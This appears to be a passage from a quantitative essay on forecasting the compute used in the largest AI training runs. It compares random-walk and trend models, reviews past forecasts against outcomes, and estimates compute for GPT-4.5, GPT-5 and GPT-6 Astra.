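| Years ahead | σ = 0.15 OOM | σ = 0.25 OOM | σ = 0.35 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8x | 2.7x | 4.1x |
| 2 | 2.5x | 4.6x | 8.4x |
| 5 | 5.3x | 16x | 49x |

Each entry is the factor either way for a 90 percent interval with seven years of history.

Two refinements from Farmer and Lafond widen the interval. If shocks carry over from year to year as strongly as in their data, the five-year factor rises from 16 to about 36. If the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same seven years, the errors follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, and the factor rises from 16 to about 26.

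The central figure is also a median. The errors are symmetric in logarithms, so in FLOP the high outcomes pull the mean far above the median. With σ = 0.25, the mean forecast for 2030 would be about four times the median. A forecast of "expected" compute should specify whether it is the mean or the median.

### Checking the assumption against the record

The dates and compute estimates of record-setting runs allow a rough check on σ. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's list of models with known cluster sizes, so the table may omit a record-holder whose hardware is unknown. It also leaves out models that developers made by training PaLM a little further.

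| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous record | Months since previous record | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – | – | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.8x | 16 | 2.1x |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9x | 6 | 9.3x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.4x | 11 | 9.5x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4x | 9 | 3.3x |
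| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0x | 14 | 5.0x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4x | 5 | 2.5x |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the training compute record grew 4.2x a year, or 0.63 orders of magnitude (OOM). In a random walk, the shock over a gap of Δ years has variance σ²Δ. Subtracting the average growth for a gap of that length from each step, then dividing the remainder by √Δ, therefore puts long and short gaps on the same scale. The six results have a standard deviation of 0.26 OOM.

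That is very close to the assumed 0.25, but six steps are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. A 90 percent interval for σ runs from 0.17 to 0.54 OOM. The five-year forecast would be accurate to within a factor of 7 at the low end of that interval and a factor of 400 at the high end.

Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more volatile, though they could only guess why. Extending their two fitted curves to growth of 4.5x a year gives a σ of 0.30 or 0.51 OOM. Both values are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3x a year, with a volatility of 0.36 OOM. The technologies most similar to AI hardware, which were transistors, memory chips and hard drives, improved 1.6x to 1.8x a year, with volatilities of only 0.10 to 0.17 OOM. Given these figures, an assumption of 0.25 OOM is reasonable,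 and if anything a little low.

A fixed trend fitted to the same seven models gives a much tighter forecast. The trend rises 4.7x a year, and the models scatter around it by only 0.18 OOM, a factor of 1.5. Its forecast for the largest run of July 2030 is 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, give or take a factor of 5. The random walk, with drift and σ estimated from these models, gives 6.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, give or take a factor of 44. The central forecasts differ by a factor of two, which is small compared with the difference between the intervals.

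The table slightly favours the fixed trend. Growth was slow for 16 months after GPT-3, then very fast for a year and a half, and by GPT-4 the record was back above the trend line. A fixed trend predicts this kind of catch-up, but a random walk can also produce it by chance, and one episode in five years isn't enough to choose between them.

### Problems with a series of records

Fitting a line to more models helps less with the shortage of data than it seems to, because the models aren't all independent. PaLM and the models built on it are an extreme case, but models that share only a company or a generation of chips probably also tend to lie on the same side of the line. If successive deviations from the line have a correlation of 0.5, 30 models provide about as much information about the average level as 10 independent ones.

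Errors in the compute estimates can look like shocks. If the estimate for one record model is too high, the step up to that model is too large and the step after it too small, and both add to the estimated volatility. Epoch AI has listed Grok 3 at both 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Replacing the lower figure in the table with the higher one raises the estimated σ from 0.26 to 0.30 OOM and the five-year factor from about 18 to about 28.

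Measurement error could account for all the volatility in the table. Even Epoch AI's best confidence grade corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.29 OOM. Each step is the difference between two estimates, so independent errors of that size would alone give the steps a standard deviation of about 0.41 OOM, more than they actually have. Either these estimates are better than their grades suggest, or the errors in successive models tend to be in the same direction. The true σ may therefore be well below 0.26. A lower σ wouldn't make the starting point more accurate, however. If the estimate for Grok 4 is off by a factor of 3, the whole random-walk forecast is too.

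A random walk with normal shocks can fall, which is impossible for a running maximum. This hardly matters over a year, since with growth of 4.5x and σ = 0.25 the chance of a negative step is about 0.5 percent, but over a month the chance is about 23 percent. The real record stays flat for months and then jumps, so a model with random waiting times and jump sizes would be more faithful, but it would be no more certain because there are only six jumps to estimate both from. The dates in the table are also release dates, which follow the end of training by a varying number of months.

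Picking the maximum also favours estimates that are too high. When several models used similar amounts of compute, the one with the largest upward error is likely to appear as the record. A constant bias would raise the estimated level of compute without changing the growth rate, but the bias has probably grown because recent estimates are based on less information.

The maximum training compute can rise just because there are more models. Epoch AI extrapolates that the number of notable models with known compute will grow from 61 in 2025 to 140 in 2030. The largest of 61 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 140 is 2.6 above. Notable models have a standard deviation of about 1.8 OOM around their trend, so the expected maximum would rise about 3.5-fold in those five years even if the typical model's compute didn't grow. The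 real effect is probably much smaller, because the size of the biggest clusters limits the largest training runs. Past growth in the maximum also already includes some of this effect, so it changes a forecast only if the number of models starts to grow faster or slower.

The variance formula assumes a constant drift and a constant σ, so it does not account for structural breaks such as the slowdown around 2018. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks in their data, but their empirical errors include the effects. Their method still worked on average across 53 technologies, but a forecaster with a single series has no such average to rely on.

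### Where the forecast starts

The projection above starts on the day of Grok 4's release, which makes growth look faster. On 22 September 2026, 14 months later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. A gap this long has a precedent, since GPT-3's record in the table lasted 16 months, but it changes the forecast a good deal.

Restarting the random-walk forecast in September 2026 at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with growth still at 4.5x a year, gives 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP for July 2030, a sixth of the earlier forecast. Including the flat period in the history lowers the drift from 4.2x to 3.2x a year and raises σ to 0.35 OOM. With the lower drift, the forecast falls to 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 3.2x rate underestimates the trend because the series starts on the day of a record and now ends in the middle of a gap between records.

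If the fixed trend line is left as fitted through Grok 4, the wait for a new record barely changes its forecast. In September 2026 the line stood at 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times the known record, and the forecast for 2030 was still 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Using this forecast in effect assumes that the shortfall is temporary and that the next record will make it up.

It is hard to say how much of the gap is real. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates month by month and warns that later revisions can change recent values. Slow cataloguing is unlikely to explain the gap, because Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release. Missing estimates are a more likely explanation. In Epoch AI's 2025 review of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 8 of the 33 had no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model without an estimate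 can't raise the running maximum, so the known maximum is best read as a lower bound on the true one.

The forecast also depends on which models the trend line is fitted to. A line through the top 5 or top 10 models passes through the middle of the group, and the largest model usually sits above it. If the largest model used three times the compute given by the line, a forecast that starts from the line will in every later year be a third of one that starts from that model and grows at the same rate. Such a forecast is reasonable for a typical frontier model, but not for the largest run.

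### Bends, damping and averages

No one appears to have published a random-walk or similar time-series model of training compute. Published projections extend a fitted growth rate, build scenarios from spending, or assume growth will slow at some point.

The simplest way to include a slowdown is to lower the trend's growth rate at a chosen future date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects a slowdown of this kind for OpenAI, using the company's own forecasts of its compute spending. In those forecasts, growth stays near the 2018–2025 rate until about 2028 and then slows. The paper assumes that the 2029–2030 rate continues after that.

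Growth in the compute used for the largest training run could slow once runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018 and could reach their economic limit around 2027. If the logarithmic growth rate fell by a third in July 2027 and nothing made up for it, growth would slow from 4.5x to 2.7x a year, and the figure for July 2030 would be 2.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a quarter of the steady projection.

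A damped trend slows down gradually. Each year's growth, in orders of magnitude, is a fixed fraction φ of the year before:

forecast = y(T) + b(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), with one term for each year ahead

With b = 4.5x a year and φ = 0.9, compute grows 3.9x in the first year and 2.4x in the fifth. The forecast for July 2030 is 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with 2.9 × 10²⁸ if φ = 0.8. The record since 2018 gives no firm basis for choosing φ, and even a value close to 1 changes the forecast greatly within five years.

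In 2022, Epoch AI published a simulation that works much like a damped trend. It assumed that growth would eventually slow from doubling every six months to doubling about every 20 months, near the pace of Moore's law, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Epoch gave 75 percent weight to the fast trend lasting about 8 more years, 20 percent to about 12 years and 5 percent to about 18.

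For each of 10,000 simulated paths, Epoch drew a reversion date and refitted the two growth rates to randomly resampled models. Growth then moved smoothly from the fast rate to the slow one, as a weighted geometric mean of the two. Epoch says the fast rate's weight is one-half at the reversion date, but its published formula gives 0.61, so the simulated slowdown comes a little later than described.

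The median projection for 2030 was 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with an interval from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁹. The interval extends much further down than up because an uncertain reversion date can only slow growth. The projection has no term for yearly shocks, which may be why the interval was so narrow in the near term. Its upper bound for 2025 was 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used 3.6 times that. Epoch AI called these results projections of past trends, not predictions.

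A forecaster who can't choose between shapes can average them. One option is to weight each model in proportion to exp(−BIC/2), where the BIC is a score that penalises a fit for extra parameters. For Epoch AI's frontier series without the AlphaGo models, the kinked line gets about 70 percent of the weight, the discontinuous line about 30 percent, and a single straight line almost none. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at the weighted average of the first two models' recent growth rates gives 7.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. But the weights depend only on past data, and both shapes assume that the latest growth rate continues.

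Averaging over possible futures changes the results more. With equal weight on steady growth at 4.5x, the kink in 2027 and damping with φ = 0.9, the average forecast is 2.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP if taken in logarithms and 4.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if taken directly. The interval should also include the disagreement between the three forecasts. The total variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central forecasts. If each path has random-walk shocks with σ = 0.25, the 90 percent factor grows from 16 to about 22. The equal weights are a judgement that data on past training runs cannot confirm.

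## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Forecasters have extended trends in training compute since at least 2018, long enough to check some of the results against the models that followed.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5x a year, which OpenAI described as roughly 10x. The fit used 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. OpenAI chose fairly well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3. The estimates are in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

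Errors of a factor of 3 matter little when the total rise is 300,000-fold, but the choice of systems is a bigger worry. The sample includes DQN, a program that played Atari games, which came a year after AlexNet and used about 200 times less compute. It omits the original Transformer of 2017, which OpenAI listed separately among results that needed only modest compute. Including a low point early in the series and omitting one late both make the trend line steeper.

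OpenAI's growth rate seems to have been about right for the period it covered, and the error came from extending it to later years. Epoch AI's 2022 study refitted roughly the same period using data on 31 models and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2 months.

OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long growth would last and that cost would eventually limit it. But it thought it would be a mistake to feel sure that the trend would stop soon, because the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, companies already owned much bigger fleets of chips for serving models to users, and many start-ups were designing new AI chips. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman went further before the US Congress that summer. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said that the company expected the trend to continue and that current methods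 allowed substantial increases each year for at least five more years. His claim about substantial increases held up, but the trend did not continue.

The extrapolation that training compute would double every 3.4 months failed almost at once. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, according to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), and GPT-3 used 3,640 in May 2020. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute should have doubled nine times in the 31 months between them.

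How far the extrapolation missed depends on its starting point. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) puts OpenAI's trendline at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release. A forecaster could also have started from AlphaGo Zero, then the largest run on record, and applied the same growth rate. The table extends both projections to later models.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | OpenAI's trendline (FLOP) | Same rate from AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) |
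|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 8.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 × 10³¹ |

GPT-3 fell short of the trendline by a factor of 5.6 and short of the AlphaGo Zero projection by a factor of about 300. The gap between the two is so wide because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend. If the line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020, it stood at only 34 in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used 1,860. On this occasion the fixed trend, which mostly ignores such a jump, did much better than a random walk, which builds on it. (The trendline is itself a little uncertain. Lyzhov judged that staying on it in early 2021 would have taken about 100 times GPT-3's compute, roughly twice what Lohn and Musser's reading implies.)

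After GPT-3, the projections' starting point matters less than their growth rate. Actual compute grew about 4.2x a year, and the ratio of projected to actual compute grew 2.7x a year. By the time of Grok 4, even the lower projection was more than 900 times too high.

The AlphaGo Zero figure is doubtful, since Epoch AI now lists the program's compute as about 250 times lower. But even without that figure, the trend overshoots. Doubling every 3.4 months from OpenAI's estimate of 79 petaflop/s-days for Google's 2016 translation system gives about 170 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

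A prediction interval of the usual width would not have helped either. With five years of history and yearly shocks of 0.25 orders of magnitude, a random-walk forecast from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 has a 90 percent interval extending a factor of 6.6 above and below the central estimate. The miss was a factor of 300, far outside that interval, so either the average growth rate had changed or AlphaGo Zero was an unrepresentative starting point.

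### Warnings about cost

Carey had pointed out within two months that the trend would soon become unaffordable. The compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so by his calculation the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Starting from that figure, a run would cost $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, after 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP, after 5 to 6 years. New chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another 3 or 4 years. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

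Carey made clear that these were upper bounds, and they turned out to be very loose. According to Lyzhov, GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, about as much as AlphaGo Zero. Spending on the largest run had barely changed and was still some 2,000 times below the level Carey thought a big company could reach, so the trend did not stop because budgets ran out. A calculation of what the world can afford gives the latest date at which growth must slow, but growth can slow long before then.

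Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 with Google's cloud prices, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At those prices, a model on the trendline would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027. They found a similar limit in chip supply. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trendline would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

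The brief concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. This was correct, but it was a safe prediction by then because GPT-3 was already well below the trend line. The brief also describes the 3.4-month doubling time as continuing more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3, but its own figure of a 600,000-fold increase between the two gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, or growth of 5.7x a year.

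Their forecast of what would come next has been less accurate. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought progress would depend more on better algorithms and on models built for particular applications. CSET, in a later summary of Lohn's work, even suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Yet GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 used 24 times as much as GPT-4. They showed that compute cannot keep growing 11.5x a year, but it can keep growing at many slower rates, including 4.5x a year.

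One calculation in the brief did come close. Lohn and Musser imagined a GPT-4 with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters and estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4 is about half that. Lohn and Musser gave no date for such a model, so their estimate was a good guess about its size but not a prediction of the growth rate.

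### Projecting forward from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI tested its range of 4x to 5x growth a year by retrodiction, which means forecasting something that has already happened. Starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it calculated the release dates that each rate would have implied for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The table gives Epoch's results for 4x and 5x, and the same calculation for three other rates.

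| Growth per year | Source of the rate | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 4x | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x | High end of Epoch AI's range | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9x | Top 10 models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 11.5x | OpenAI's 2018 fit | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
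| – | Estimated actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The training compute of both models falls between the 4x and 5x projections. But Epoch AI derived that range from data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the test is partly circular.

Epoch AI acknowledged that a forecaster in June 2020 would have had much less data. The data up to that point give growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the frontier. Epoch AI considered the resulting projection far more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini. However, someone forecasting the largest run would naturally have used the frontier rate, which overshoots GPT-4 by a factor of 3 and Gemini by a factor of 5. The geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7x, would have worked very well, but nobody had a good reason to use it in 2020. OpenAI's rate, the best-known published rate at the time,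 overshoots GPT-4 by a factor of 14.

The forecast also depends on the starting model. Megatron-Turing NLG held the record in October 2021 with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from that point gives 6 to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4, about a third of the compute it is estimated to have used. GPT-3 happened to lie close to the trend that later models followed, while Megatron-Turing NLG lay below it.

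A fairer test uses only models released after Epoch AI published its range. In May 2024, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from that model's release gives 2.7 to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ for July 2025, when it released Grok 4. Grok 3 is estimated to have used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 5.0 × 10²⁶. This is probably the best result any simple extrapolation of training compute has had.

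This check also makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it uses only days when a new record appeared. On the day before Grok 3 came out, the largest known run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the same forecast was 5 to 7 times too high. In late September 2026, with Grok 4 still holding the record, the forecast was 5 to 9 times too high. The current gap is therefore only a little larger than the one Grok 3 closed in 2025.

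Extending the original retrodiction to Grok 4 runs into the same difficulty. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives a projection of 3.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 falls within that range. Both models set compute records when they were released, and the implied growth between them is 4.2x to 4.3x a year, depending on how GPT-3's compute is rounded. But growth in the record from GPT-3 was 2.9x a year if measured to the day before Grok 3's release, and 4.4x if measured to the day of the release.

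Dating runs by when they took place rather than by release removes some of this noise. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, puts GPT-4's 2022 pre-training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 2024 pre-training of Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at possibly 3 × 10²⁶. That is a 15-fold rise in two years, or 3.9x a year. The essay's totals are rough, and it relies on the same leaked GPT-4 figures as most other sources, but the result is close to the low end of Epoch AI's range.

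### Counting models above a threshold

Epoch AI backtested its 2025 projection of how many models will pass given levels of training compute. It fitted the projection to data up to 2022, and separately to data up to 2019, then compared the predicted and actual numbers of new models above four high compute thresholds in 2024. The average error was 5 models for the forecast two years ahead and 8.5 for the forecast five years ahead.

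Epoch AI took this as some assurance that its projections to 2030 were roughly right. The accuracy of the extrapolation from pre-GPT-3 data is encouraging. But an average error across thresholds hides that an error of 5 models is much more serious when the true count is 5 than when it is 50. Both tests also use the same target year, so an unusual 2024 would affect both. For the backtest, Epoch AI extended the average compute trend, whereas the full projection builds the trend from spending and hardware. The spending scenarios therefore remain untested.

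Kumar and Manning (2025) used a different method in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected all the compute used for AI, growing at a median of 4.1x a year, allocated 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They got the 4.1x by combining 6.3x from the historical record with 3.4x from an outside forecast, and chose to give the outside forecast three times the weight.

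When Kumar and Manning ran their method backwards, all 12 observed model counts for 2020 to 2023 fell inside its 90 percent intervals. For example, 19 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2023, and the interval was 13 to 44. They called this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems too strong. They had fitted the method to those same years. In four of the 12 cases, both the forecast and the count were zero. The counts are also cumulative, so a good result in one year makes a good result in the next more likely. Even if the other eight were independent, correct 90 percent intervals would contain all eight about 43 percent of the time.

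The two forecasts for models above 10²⁶ FLOP look like this:

| By the start of | Epoch AI, median scenario | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2027 | about 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |

Epoch AI's forecast and Kumar and Manning's agree well for the first two years, though both start from Epoch AI's database and so share its gaps. Epoch AI's other scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models by the start of 2027, a wider range than Kumar and Manning's interval.

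Nobody appears to have published a score for these forecasts at 10²⁶ FLOP, and scoring them fairly would be hard. The database can count only models with a compute estimate, and about a quarter of the models in Epoch AI's 2025 review had none. If the same share were missing at 10²⁶ FLOP, a true count of 30 would appear as about 23. Errors in the estimates can also put models near the threshold on the wrong side of it. The forecasters count a base model and its later versions as one model, so counting product names would give too high a total.

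Forecasts for other compute thresholds can be partly checked. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025, with a median of 45. Epoch AI's review had already found 33 by June, just above the low end of that interval.

No known model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP by late September 2026, although Epoch AI's median scenario implied that the first would arrive early that year. The scenario places the first such models about a year after the first model above 10²⁶, which was Grok 3 in February 2025. Kumar and Manning were more cautious, forecasting a median of two models at 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Their interval ran from zero to five, so the absence of any known model so far is still consistent with their forecast.

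Even an accurate forecast of how many models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP would be weak evidence about whether compute grows 4x or 5x a year. In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the near-term count depends heavily on how many models come close to the largest training run, and that depends mainly on how many companies can keep up. The count could still rise as predicted if the largest run stopped growing while rivals caught up with it.

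### Crowd forecasts

Public forecasting platforms have asked about the largest training run for years, with few usable results. Metaculus' *Maximum compute used in AI training* (2021) took forecasts for a series of dates until March 2025, but is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2030. Metaculus (2024) also asked about a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the community gave it a 90 percent chance. That forecast was probably right but was never scored, because Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, a month before Grok 3 passed that level.

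Training cost depends on chip prices as well as compute. The first figure to resolve in Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* was $178 million. The crowd's median forecast had been $128 million, too low by a factor of 1.4, which is a small error by the standards of this field. The result fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, which ran from $60 million to $214 million. One resolved question is too few to judge whether the crowd's intervals are the right width.

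RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* concerns a training run of at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. Growth of 4.5x a year from Grok 4's release would bring the largest run to 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. If growth instead restarted from the same record in September 2026, the largest run would reach 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To resolve the question, the organisers will rely first on what developers say about their training compute, then on Epoch AI's estimates, and will turn to outside experts only if Epoch AI has stopped making estimates. A company could therefore pass 10²⁷ FLOP in time without the question resolving as yes, if it published too little for anyone to tell.

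## Evidence from individual models and company computing capacity

OpenAI may already have trained a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without anyone outside the company being able to tell. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model had required its largest training run so far and described the run by the number of chips. Few leading developers disclose more than that, so recent compute estimates depend on inferences from hardware, spending, benchmark scores and executives' remarks. This evidence can sometimes show which of two models used more compute, but it rarely gives a figure reliable enough for estimating a growth rate.

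### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much compute for each numbered GPT model as for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

To continue OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold increases, GPT-5 would have required 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth of 4.5x a year from GPT-4 gives only 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by August 2025, so even a GPT-5 exactly on the trend would have broken the pattern. The drop in compute still needs an explanation.

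Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. Around September 2024 they found better ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with 100 units of pre-training compute and 1 of post-training, tripling post-training takes only 2 extra units, compared with 200 for pre-training.

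Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training matches the performance that had taken $200 million of pre-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are even rougher, since Epoch AI's note to the same article puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4.

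OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch argues that both would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly, which makes experiments on a large model slow and expensive, and good post-training data take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch thinks OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had.

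A shortage of chips would also explain the smaller run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 200,000 H100s would take 146 days. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve users and run experiments, and Josh You said that using around half of them for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible".

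Both explanations imply that the pause was temporary. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch therefore expected the imbalance to last not much more than a year, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It noted that a shortage of good pre-training data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent this.

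### How large was GPT-4.5?

Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

The hardware evidence suggests a much larger run. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, that gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle estimate of about 2.6 × 10²⁶. The benchmark figure would be right only if the middle-sized cluster had run at about 10 percent utilisation.

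The hardware figure is the better one here. Inferring compute from scores assumes that a model performs about as well as others of its size, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. The method underestimates the compute used to train a model that performs poorly for its size. The choice of estimate also affects how much compute GPT-5 could have used, given Epoch's claim that it used less than GPT-4.5. The limit is about three times GPT-4's compute if GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but about 12 times if it used 2.6 × 10²⁶.

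### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000. (The article speaks of 100,000 server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Huang must have meant GPUs.)

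Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI appears to have published a FLOP figure for Astra, but a rough range is easy to calculate. One GB200, the earlier of the two Grace Blackwell versions, is equivalent to 2.53 H100s according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 100,000 GB200s and the training duration of GPT-4.5.

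| Utilisation | 90 days (FLOP) | 165 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 percent | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 50 percent | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

Training at 8 bits could double any of these figures. The first row matters because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. If most of the run was reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, Astra could have used more chips than any earlier OpenAI model and still have fallen short of Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

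Epoch's forecast for GPT-6 was probably right. OpenAI's description implies that it was, and Astra's cluster was 2.5 to 6 times as fast as GPT-4.5's. There is less support for a return to the old growth rate. If the record had grown 4.5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra's training compute would reach that level only with a long run, high utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. Assuming 30 to 50 percent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, OpenAI's training compute grew 2.6x to 3.6x a year from GPT-4 to Astra.

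You estimated that no new pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra doesn't show whether that estimate was right, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company divided the run's compute between pre-training and the later stages.

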